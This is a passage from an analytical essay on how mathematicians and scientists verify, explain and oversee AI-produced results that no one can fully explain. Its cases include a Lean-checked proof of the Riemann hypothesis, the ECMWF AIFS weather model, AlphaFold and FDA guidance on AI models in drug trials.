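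The check took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its library, declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct and went through Buzzard's questions one by one. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. People wrote it, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Dozens of volunteers ran Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to the usual axioms of set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

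Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He documents the check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Tymoczko could still call all this an experiment, but few experiments have been independently repeated so many times.

Alpöge said on 23 November that the widely repeated page count for the written version, more than 250,000, was a joke, according to DoNews' *数学家Alpöge澄清黎曼猜想证明争议*, a machine-written brief on a Chinese news site. The brief also reports that he admitted the Lean code contains redundant and low-quality material, which does not affect whether it is correct.

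*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". He and the volunteers readily believed it anyway. In a single statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof and looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. This is strong evidence against premise 3 of the argument about trust, at least for experts who have a good way to check an answer. They wanted an understanding they didn't have, but this didn't make them trust the result any less. However, they did understand Lean and the statement of the theorem, and most people who consult an AI model have nothing comparable.

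The case also differs from the proof of the four-colour theorem because the machine supplied some of the ideas as well as doing the tedious work. Appel and Haken knew why their method would work and needed a computer to check the cases. Alpöge chose the general direction, but McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### How far digestion has got

Mathematicians "digest" a proof by turning it into ideas that others can explain, teach and reuse. On the day the Riemann proof was announced, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it and two other new AI-assisted results by how fully each had been digested. The result about an idealised fluid came first, with a proof that people could read. The result about a more realistic fluid came second, with a paper that had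 a broadly clear strategy but still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

By the end of November, several groups had made progress, most of them with AI help. McBurnett lists a new version of the Lean proof, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut to about 300,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, a person could read that in about five months. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account that identifies the steps accepted on trust. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them, and it refers readers to the Lean code for some of what remains.

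Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), shows which parts people can already follow. The argument has three stages:

1. The proof establishes a ceiling on certain weighted sums over primes. For arbitrarily large numbers *Y*, these sums stay below roughly the square root of *x* for every *x* from *Y* to *Y* to the power 3/2.
2. A zero with real part above ½ would cause a ripple too large to stay under that ceiling. So there are no such zeros.
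3. The relevant zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line where the real part is ½. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left, and all of them lie on the line.

The last stage takes a few seconds to grasp, and specialists understand the second well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which establishes the ceiling using chains of about √*x* "theta lifts" (operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another) and several other large theories. Buzzard's remark is therefore true mainly of the first stage. People know why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they can't yet explain to a colleague why the ceiling holds.

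Within ten days of the announcement, Axiom had extended the method to another family of functions, though its result still depends on three published theorems. At that point, the readable accounts of the argument still had large gaps. One of Alison Hills's tests of understanding is whether someone can adapt an argument to new cases. If machines can do the adapting, passing this test may no longer show that people understand the argument.

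### What the problems were for

Many mathematicians were unhappy about AI proofs before either of these two appeared. On 11 September, days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had a new idea, which others then discussed, simplified and put into textbooks. The medallists fear that if companies produce solutions for their own sake, a large number of true-or-false verdicts could crowd out this work.

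The two prime number results support the first half of this argument. In November, mathematicians learned that the Riemann hypothesis was true although nobody could explain the whole proof, so solving a problem no longer implies understanding it. The second half is less certain, because the quasi-Riemann proof led experts to connections they had missed for years, and the Riemann proof set off a rush to explain it. But these were among the most famous problems in the subject. OpenAI released 376 other results on the same day, and Buzzard notes that for many of its papers nobody has yet run even the basic checks on the Lean code. If AI proofs do crowd out understanding, they will probably do so first in lesser-known results that nobody has time to work through.

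Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to understand, and see problems as a means to that, to those who mainly want to solve problems, and see understanding as the means. He does not want to tell a large part of the profession, including himself, that its temperament is wrong.

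Some of the best evidence for the medallists' view comes from his own childhood, as he recognises. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 and 6. He discovered that *n*th powers always end in a constant row, equal to 1 × 2 × … × *n*. This did not help him prove the theorem, but because of it he later understood the topic much better at school than he would have otherwise. If someone had simply told him that the theorem was true, he might have missed this.

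Gowers is right that mathematicians differ, but the Riemann proof does not satisfy all the problem-solvers either. Those who wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true got their answer on 21 November, but those who hoped to prove it themselves lost their chance. Some of the unhappiness about AI proofs may therefore come from losing the pursuit, which even a perfectly clear explanation would not restore.

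### Whether mathematicians need to understand everything

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will look weaker with time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he grants that understanding is what makes mathematics valuable, but argues that it is always selective and partly a luxury. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they do not fully understand, and no one can fully absorb the thousands of pages that classify the finite simple groups. In his view, a machine-made proof that Lean has checked gives mathematicians one more tool. He compares the change to navigation, where finding longitude once took great skill that is no longer needed.

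The Riemann hypothesis is a very good example for Nguyen's argument. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". When the proof passed its checks, all of these results became unconditional without anyone having to understand the proof. They are exactly as secure as they would be if the proof were two pages long.

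His comparisons are weaker. A sailor can use satellite navigation without understanding it because engineers understand it and can repair it. Specialists understood the parts of the classification, even if no one person understood them all, but in late November nobody understood the hardest part of the Riemann proof. Zeilberger suggested in 2007 that people could stop following proofs if they understood the algorithm that produced them. That suits a program like Appel and Haken's, but Claude is a learned system, and nobody knows what algorithm it follows.

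In his response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU, agrees with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding, but asks why they assume that AI will become superb at proving theorems but remain poor at explaining them. He also points out that universities and journals rewarded output for decades, so it is odd to blame machines for producing it efficiently.

There is evidence for both answers to his question. AI systems drafted most of the readable accounts of the Riemann proof within days, which no group of people could have done. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, experts graded the solutions on correctness and exposition. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor changes. But Tao (2026) finds in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI-written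 mathematics often dwells on trivialities and hurries past what is new. Claude's own write-up of the Riemann proof fitted this description, since its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½.

It is harder to train AI systems to explain mathematics than to prove theorems, because correct proofs can be rewarded automatically using a proof checker, while no program can reliably do the same for insight. Explanations will therefore probably lag behind proofs, though they could eventually become good. If they do, the medallists will have much less reason to fear that nobody will digest the ideas. Their concern for students who learn by struggling with problems, as Gowers did, would remain.

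### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than the medallists and question whether AI has really solved these problems. They distinguish two notions of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. In the intelligible sense, it consists of ideas that people can grasp, pass on and build on. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a long and complicated proof without having the ideas first. AI has separated them, and the two philosophers argue that a real solution needs both.

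*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* applies this to the Riemann hypothesis. It adds that a proof should give people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, since anyone can in principle check the proof alone.

This argument demands that people be able to check a proof for themselves and to understand it. The Riemann proof meets the first demand fairly well, since dozens of people ran the code themselves and did not have to take Alpöge's word for anything. They did need large computers. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could finish only after the company gave him access to one with 96 processor cores. But a reader of a traditional proof in number theory needs years of training, which is also hard to come by. Running the code did not give the volunteers any idea of why the theorem is true, so the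 objection about intelligibility remains, and it is a strong one. Whether to say that this proof is missing something important, or that it is not a proof at all, is largely a matter of definition.

De Toffoli and Duede also accept that an intelligible argument can fail to prove anything, and an example appeared on the same day as Alpöge's code. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading it for months, but that people using AI models reported problems within about eight hours of its release. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument rested on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Reading Masullo's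 proof did not tell people whether the hypothesis was true, whereas readers of Alpöge's code knew that the theorem was true even though they could not read its proof.

Both cases fit Weatherall and Wolfson's argument that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have "epistemic value", by which they mean its ability to do what mathematicians need proofs to do. In their view, good proofs can usually be translated into formal systems because logicians designed those systems to capture reasoning that mathematicians already accepted. They therefore reject the common view among philosophers that an ordinary proof works because someone could, in principle, turn it into a formal one.

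It is easy to agree with Weatherall and Wolfson that formal correctness is not *sufficient*. On 21 November, the Riemann proof was as correct as a proof can be, but nobody had yet learned a method from it that they could teach. However, their conclusion that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics seems too strong. Proofs have several uses, and this one immediately settled hundreds of conditional theorems. Everything people have since learned about the argument also started from its code. The conclusion is even harder to defend for the quasi-Riemann proof, because experts found a new connection between old ideas by reading what a machine had generated.

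The claim that correctness is not *necessary* has better historical support. Lamé's mistaken proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, drew attention to number systems that later became a field of study. Masullo's paper might also contain useful ideas. But an incorrect proof cannot establish the assumption on which a conditional theorem depends. Its value depends on what other people can correctly prove using its ideas.

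### From a proof to a theory

In an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao asks what should happen after someone finds a proof, rather than arguing over the word "proof". He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, then adds what that goal leaves out. Many solutions are wrong, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof may be incomprehensible, so somebody has to explain it clearly. Even a clear explanation achieves little until other mathematicians absorb it and use it in their own work. The best results then become part of the standard theory that students learn, usually in a more general form and with what Tao calls the "right proof rather than its first proof". The table shows where the Riemann proof stood in this sequence ten days after its release.

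| Stage | The Riemann proof at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generating a proof | Finished |
| Verifying it | Finished within a day of release |
| Explaining it | Several partial accounts, all with steps taken on trust |
| Absorbing and accepting it | Wide acceptance of the theorem, little use of its ideas by people |
| Making it part of standard theory | Not started |

The quasi-Riemann proof had got further in less than two weeks, since number theorists could already explain its main idea. Tao expects AI to speed up the early stages most and the last stages least, because the last stages depend on people reaching agreement. Proofs would then pile up between stages, which he calls "proof indigestion". He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, reviewing and reworking what others have found.

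Tao also warns that an explanation can be too well written. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. An AI system may remove them, so that routine steps and deep ones read equally smoothly and the text is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Tao illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered in frustrated notes as a young man. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

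His evidence is mostly personal, and Tao was an exceptional reader. Other students may have given up on Bourgain. Still, the claim fits the experiments in which longer and more fluent explanations raised people's confidence without improving their judgement. Authors could also put the warnings back deliberately. Naskręcki's atlas shows where the difficulty lies, and Rubinstein's guide lists exactly what it does not prove. Researchers could test whether such warnings are enough by giving students a polished proof, the same proof with its hard steps marked, and a rougher human version, then asking them to prove something similar without help.

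Tao proposes a rule of thumb that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would consider even a computer-verified proof incomplete if no person could properly explain it. By this standard, the Riemann proof is incomplete, though it is certainly correct.

The mathematical profession had already begun to write its own rules. A working group including Jarod Alper and Michael Barany published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) in June, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the AI systems and other software they use, preferably in a separate section of each paper. Credit stays with people, and human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of their arguments and for citing earlier work, whatever tools they used. The declaration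 also asks mathematical organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication and not to accept press releases or blog posts as substitutes. It suggests that they might require people to describe the central arguments that automated tools produce.

Alpöge followed some of these rules by disclosing his use of Claude and putting his own name to the result. The rule on responsibility is harder to apply. Because of Lean, an author who has not read 17 million lines can answer for the theorem's truth by answering for the statement and the checks. The author still cannot answer for the citations, since an argument that draws on so much earlier work may use somebody's idea without anyone having noticed. A journal that required a human description of the central argument could publish the quasi-Riemann proof as soon as number theorists had written it up, but it would have to hold back the Riemann proof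 until someone could explain where the ceiling on those sums over primes comes from.

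## How the sciences adopt and oversee systems they cannot explain

A journal can hold back a proof until somebody explains it, and the delay usually harms no one. Weather forecasters and doctors often have to act within hours, and they have no program like Lean to verify that an answer is correct. The empirical sciences are therefore a harder test of the argument's conclusion that people will adopt opaque systems more slowly and watch them more closely. Weather forecasters, protein researchers and drug regulators have each had to decide what evidence justifies using such a system and who should check it.

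### A weather model that learned from the past

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services. Its traditional model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), solves equations for how the atmosphere moves. Its newer model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), is a neural network that learned from weather records since 1979. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The network receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on one chip.

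The Centre ran AIFS publicly four times a day from October 2023 and made it operational on 25 February 2025. On the weather of 2023, its medium-range forecasts were as accurate as those of the physics model, IFS, made for 12 to 24 hours less ahead. A six-day AIFS forecast was therefore about as good as a five-day IFS forecast, or slightly worse. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports errors 5 to 15% lower for most variables. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better, but it tends to underestimate their strength.

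Nobody can tell from the network's weights why it forecasts rain for Thursday. The network has no built-in laws of physics, and an early version sometimes predicted negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues prevented this by building limits into the network's output, which also made its rain forecasts more accurate. They write that good overall scores are not enough to build trust, because forecasters also want physically plausible output and weather patterns they recognise. This gives premise 3 some support, but these forecasters are asking only for answers that make sense to them, not for an explanation of the model.

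Anyone can do most of the checking by comparing Tuesday's forecast with Tuesday's weather. ECMWF also publishes scores and lists of known faults, and a committee of its member states reviews its forecasts. ECMWF publishes a list of known faults for the physics model too, so having such a list does not by itself show that the opaque system is supervised more closely.

The Centre still runs both models, partly because they do different jobs. IFS works on a 9-kilometre grid and AIFS on a 31-kilometre one, and AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that the physics-based system helps to produce. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), the aim is to combine the two approaches without replacing physical modelling. Adoption was not especially slow. A timeline in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington,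 2026) dates the first AI model with skill comparable to IFS to December 2022, a little over two years before AIFS became operational.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Daily checking provides little evidence about how a model handles events that almost never happen. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied such events using FourCastNet, another AI weather model. They trained some copies on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and others on the same data except the times when a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above was active. They then tested the copies on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category.

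All the copies were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, but those trained without strong tropical cyclones could not forecast one. They predicted that Hurricane Lee in 2023 would weaken and then slowly recover to moderate strength, but its winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were unreliable. Removing the strong storms had also removed a quarter of the data, so the researchers trained more copies with a random quarter missing, and these did as well as the copies trained on all the data.

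Copies trained without the strong storms of only one ocean did much better, because they could apply what they had learned from storms elsewhere. A storm that is unprecedented in one place may therefore resemble others in the training data of a model trained on the whole world. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Dubai rainfall of 2024, which two AI models forecast up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the heaviest in the region's training data.

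In the 73 studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, AI models were mostly better at forecasting extreme temperatures and the paths of cyclones, while physics models were better at forecasting how intense an event would be. The largest study they found on record-breaking weather, by Zhang and colleagues, compared forecasts for places where heat, cold or wind went beyond anything in the training period. The physics model beat three AI models at nearly all forecast ranges, and the AI models fell further short the more an event exceeded the old record.

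The AI models in that study gave a single forecast each, which training had pushed towards the average of the possible outcomes, so the results don't show that AI models cannot go beyond their training data. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 41. The best average forecast is 40. If the record is broken, the high will be 42 and this forecast will be two degrees too low, even though the forecaster judged the chances perfectly. A fairer test would check whether a model gives a one-in-three chance of breaking the record.

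*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer AI systems that produce many possible forecasts. Two days ahead, all four scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record temperatures, by 18 to 34% for heat and 34 to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead the advantage was much smaller, and the results for wind were mixed. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also reports that such systems miss far fewer heat records than the physics ensemble.

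These results need careful reading. For one system, about 99% of the improvement in predicting heat came from times when no record was broken, so it was mainly better at avoiding false alarms. Only 28 cases were left at the most extreme level of heat. Some rankings reversed when Van Velthoven and colleagues changed the dataset they used as the true weather.

### Protein shapes without a theory of folding

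A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a neural network that John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2021, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. They had entered it in a blind contest to predict shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

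Adoption was fast. Within about two years of the contest, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had released more than 200 million predicted structures. By the time Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, over two million people had used the system. There is little sign that its opacity discouraged anyone from using it.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, but not how the chain folds into it, which biologists also wanted to know. Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested in 2022 whether AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs nevertheless contained information about the folding process. They compared the intermediate shapes that the programs generated while making a prediction with experiments on how real proteins fold. The programs contained some information about folding pathways, but predicted them less well than a trivial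 rule based on features such as the length of the chain. Like the network that predicted orbits without the law of gravitation, AlphaFold can be right about the result without representing the process that leads to it.

People do understand one important reason why AlphaFold works. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so related proteins from many species contain clues about which parts are close together. Biologists had studied this pattern long before AlphaFold, and AlphaFold's designers built the network to use it. In Emily Sullivan's terms, this is part of the link between the model and the world.

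Every prediction also comes with estimates of its reliability. Each amino acid gets a score from 0 to 100. Above 90, biologists can usually trust the position in detail, while a score below 50 often means that this stretch has no fixed shape. A separate estimate covers how parts of the protein lie relative to each other. Biologists need both estimates because a protein may consist of two rigid parts joined by a flexible strand, and each part may score 95 even though the predicted angle between them is little more than a guess. A biologist who looked only at the first score could design an experiment around a gap between the parts that does not exist.

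In a 2023 *Nature Methods* study, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues checked AlphaFold's confidence scores against laboratory measurements. Many predictions matched the measurements very closely, but about a tenth of the most confident ones contained substantial errors. The researchers recommended treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". Crystallographers routinely do this, using a predicted shape as a first guess for interpreting their X-ray data and correcting it where the data disagree. The people who check AlphaFold are therefore mostly its users, who know about proteins and need to know very little about the network.

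### Seven steps for a medicine

Users cannot do this when a drug company relies on AI to show that a medicine is safe, because patients have no laboratory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore set out seven steps in draft guidance in January 2025:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's "context of use", meaning what exactly it will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
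3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much influence the model has and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The guidance illustrates the third step with a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants an AI model to identify low-risk trial participants who can go home after a dose, while the others stay in hospital for 24 hours. The risk is high because the decision depends on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, but the risk is lower because staff also measure a sample from every batch.

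The steps become demanding when the risk is high. Suppose the first company tests its model on 300 people the model labels low-risk, and none of them has the reaction. By the rule of three (3/*n*), the true rate could still be about 1% of the people sent home. If the evidence is too weak, the company can keep working with the model by testing it more thoroughly, adding safeguards, changing it, or bringing in other evidence to reduce its influence.

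None of the steps requires anyone to explain why the model reached a particular output. In the guidance, the FDA acknowledges that this can be difficult to find out, and it asks companies to describe how they built and trained the model. But it defines credibility as trust in how the model performs in its context of use, which is close to computational reliabilism. The FDA adapted its approach from a standard that engineers wrote for computer simulations of medical devices, and engineers know the equations in those simulations. Here too, the scrutiny depends mainly on what could go wrong and less on how opaque the model is.

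In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for general use in drug trials, AIM-NASH, which scores liver biopsies for signs of a severe form of fatty liver disease. Pathologists often disagree about these scores, which makes it harder to tell whether a drug works. The European Medicines Agency, which had accepted the tool in March, reported that its makers trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists. A pathologist still reviews every score and can reject it. The tool may need this safeguard for a long time because its scores, unlike a temperature forecast, can't be checked against an independent correct answer.

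The FDA's guidance does not cover drug discovery. A company can choose a drug target from an AlphaFold prediction without justifying the choice to the FDA, since a bad choice should fail in later experiments. Scientists can freely use an unexplained answer that will be checked later, but they need much more evidence for the same answer if no further checks follow.

### What scientists say they need

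Researchers who study forests and wildlife increasingly have access to large networks trained on satellite images. Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026), in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, examined 89 of them. The makers of 26 had not released the trained network, so nobody else could use it without repeating the training. Nearly all of the other 63 came with the code and data to reproduce their published scores, but only one had built-in tools for explaining its output, and none had a documented way to estimate the uncertainty of a particular prediction.

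Young and colleagues also surveyed 11 researchers at a conservation centre. Ten answered a question about what would matter most for trusting AI output in a publication or a policy recommendation. Five chose a clear picture of where the model is confident and where it is uncertain, much like AlphaFold's confidence scores. Three chose high accuracy on standard tests, and only one chose an explanation of the model's reasoning. Ten of the 11 also checked results by comparing some of them with detailed images, and nine asked whether the patterns made ecological or geographical sense.

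Their comments show that they still cared about understanding. One feared "losing understanding of what is actually happening" and so misinterpreting the results. Another worried about being unable to connect ecological patterns to mechanisms. Both wanted to understand the forest more than the network. The sample is far too small to represent ecologists, but it suggests researchers may separate the two kinds of understanding more carefully than in the original argument.

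One participant, who uses such models' results in policy work, feared that countries would reject them "even if they are obviously better than things they are using". Such rejection would slow adoption, as the argument predicts, but the participant did not give opacity as the reason. More ordinary obstacles were common. When Young and colleagues asked what stopped people from adapting a model to their own work, the most frequent answer was the effort of preparing data.

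Physicists have tried to say more exactly when understanding a model matters. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for how well people can understand a model's structure, and "explainability" for how well they can connect the model to what they already know about its subject. For example, astronomers use a simple formula to describe how matter is spread through clouds of dark matter. The formula is easy to follow, so it is interpretable, but nobody can fully explain why the clouds have that shape.

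On this view, a physicist who wants a fast imitation of a trusted simulation needs little interpretability, but she needs enough explainability to know in physical terms where the imitation works and where it breaks down. To claim a discovery, she needs a lot of both, because she has to check the result and show how it changes existing knowledge. Gambhir and colleagues think that nearly all scientific work needs some explainability.

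Sun and colleagues explain that a cyclone's path depends largely on large-scale winds, which are common in the training data of AI weather models, while extreme intensity is rare. A forecaster who knows this can rely on the predicted path and doubt the predicted strength without understanding the model's weights. Gambhir and colleagues conjecture, less convincingly, that any model with predictive value must have something explainable about it. They list AlphaFold among models that are neither interpretable nor explainable, then point out in a footnote that matching mutations help to explain its predictions. If people can always find some explanation afterwards, the conjecture will be very hard to refute, and it offers little guidance on whether to use a model before they have found one.

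Larger surveys cover AI tools in general. The publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in 2025 and found that 84% used AI in their work, up from 57% a year earlier, while the share who worried about inaccurate or invented output rose from 51% to 64%. Many researchers evidently rely on tools they do not fully trust. Wiley's respondents were volunteers and may have differed between the two years. Their worries were also about errors, so the survey does not show how many would object to an accurate tool that nobody could explain. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that growing distrust slows adoption.

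### Debts that compound

In 2019, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, gave the name "intellectual debt" to what builds up when people discover that something works, use it, and put off finding out why. Taking on this debt can be sensible, since few patients would have wanted to wait for aspirin until somebody could explain how it worked.

The debt becomes more dangerous when unexplained systems affect each other. Researchers can test ten drugs one by one, but those drugs form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Testing every combination becomes impossible as the number of drugs grows, and researchers who don't know how the drugs work can't tell which combinations to worry about.

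Zittrain also describes two Amazon booksellers selling a book about flies. Every day, one seller's program set its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other seller's program set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% a day. At that rate a $100 book would pass $1 million in 39 days, and the cheapest copy did reach $1.7 million. Both rules were simple enough for a biologist to work out what had happened by watching the prices, which could be much harder with two learned systems.

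Something similar happened to AIFS. According to Pinnington, it performed very well at first, but then blobs of rain began to appear in its forecasts far from any real weather system. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* describes forecast rain that kept returning to the same places, including one in the Fens in England and another in southern Mongolia, even under high pressure and a cloudless sky. The forecasts usually showed a millimetre or two a day, but sometimes 25.

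AIFS had learned to predict rain from soil moisture, because rain makes soil wet and the two go together in the training data. False rain appeared in its forecasts when the Centre introduced a new version of its physics model, which changed the soil moisture values that AIFS received. The Centre corrected those values and retrained AIFS with a hundredth of the previous emphasis on soil moisture, and the false rain disappeared.

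Engineers could find the missing explanation within months because they ran both systems and the symptom was easy to see. If a hospital fed AIFS forecasts into a program that predicts admissions, and an insurer fed those predictions into another program, the insurer's staff would have little chance of tracing a strange result back to a field in the Fens.

### More papers on fewer topics

Individual scientists may have good reasons to use systems they cannot explain, even when science as a whole would do better to work out the explanations. In a 2026 *Nature* article, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became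 leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

Hao and colleagues mapped scientific papers by how similar their content was, and found that papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than the others. Scientists also engaged with each other's work 22% less, as measured by how often papers that build on the same earlier work cite each other. The researchers think AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data. Messeri and Crockett had warned of a similar narrowing.

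The study cannot show that AI caused any of these differences. Suppose scientists in well-funded laboratories publish six papers a year and others publish one, whether or not they use AI. If 80% of AI users but only 20% of non-users work in well-funded laboratories, users will average five papers and non-users two, so AI will seem to multiply output by 2.5. The narrowing might also have other causes, such as funders who favour particular subjects. The data go back decades, so most of the AI in them is older and more specialised than today's language models.

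The personal rewards are large, even if using AI accounts for only part of them, while the narrowing is small and spread over everyone. A young scientist who waits to understand AI before using it may lose a job to one who doesn't wait. She therefore has a reason to adopt opaque systems quickly, whether or not she trusts them.

### What an overseer has to understand

Someone who supervises an opaque system might understand the subject its outputs concern, the model itself, or only the tests it has passed. The failures of weather models show which errors a supervisor can catch with each kind of knowledge. The second row of the table comes from the experiment with FourCastNet, and the other rows come from AIFS.

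| Failure | Someone who knows only the tests | Someone who understands the model | Someone who understands the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain from a cloudless sky at a few fixed places | Could easily miss it, because global scores hardly change | Could find the false link between soil and rain before it causes trouble | Sees at once that the forecast is wrong |
| A Category 5 storm forecast as a moderate one | Misses it unless the tests include such storms | Knows that the training data had none, and is suspicious | May miss it, because a moderate storm is plausible |
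| Less than zero rain | Catches it if the tests check for impossible values | Sees that nothing in the network prevents it | Sees at once that the forecast is wrong |

Knowledge of the weather is most useful for catching forecasts that are absurd. It helps less with forecasts that are wrong but plausible, which are probably more dangerous because people will act on them. A meteorologist might notice that the sea is unusually warm and suspect that Hurricane Lee will strengthen, but this takes skill and time.

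Tests are best at finding errors that are common or that somebody has thought to look for. Avantika Gori tested two AI models on about 200 storms. In Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, she says that people can't always see how such large models make their predictions, which makes systematic evaluation "critically important". She and her colleagues had to know which features of a storm to examine, so the people who design tests need to understand the subject, even if those who read the results do not.

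Understanding the model would in principle catch all three failures, but it is by far the hardest to achieve, and nobody has a complete account of AIFS. Partial knowledge was still very useful. An overseer needs only a list of what was in the training data to see the danger with the strong storms. Engineers had to identify just one bad connection to remove the false rain, and could leave the rest of the network unexplained. They found that connection only after the fault had appeared, so this kind of understanding is more useful for repairing failures than for preventing them.

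### The cost of waiting

If ECMWF had insisted on a full explanation before using AIFS, forecasters would still be waiting, and would have lost up to a day's warning of some storms. Under the same rule, biologists would have had to do without AlphaFold until someone solved a problem that had been open for half a century. Demanding understanding first can therefore cause real harm. The people harmed by a delay are harder to identify than those harmed by a faulty system, so regulators may give them too little weight.

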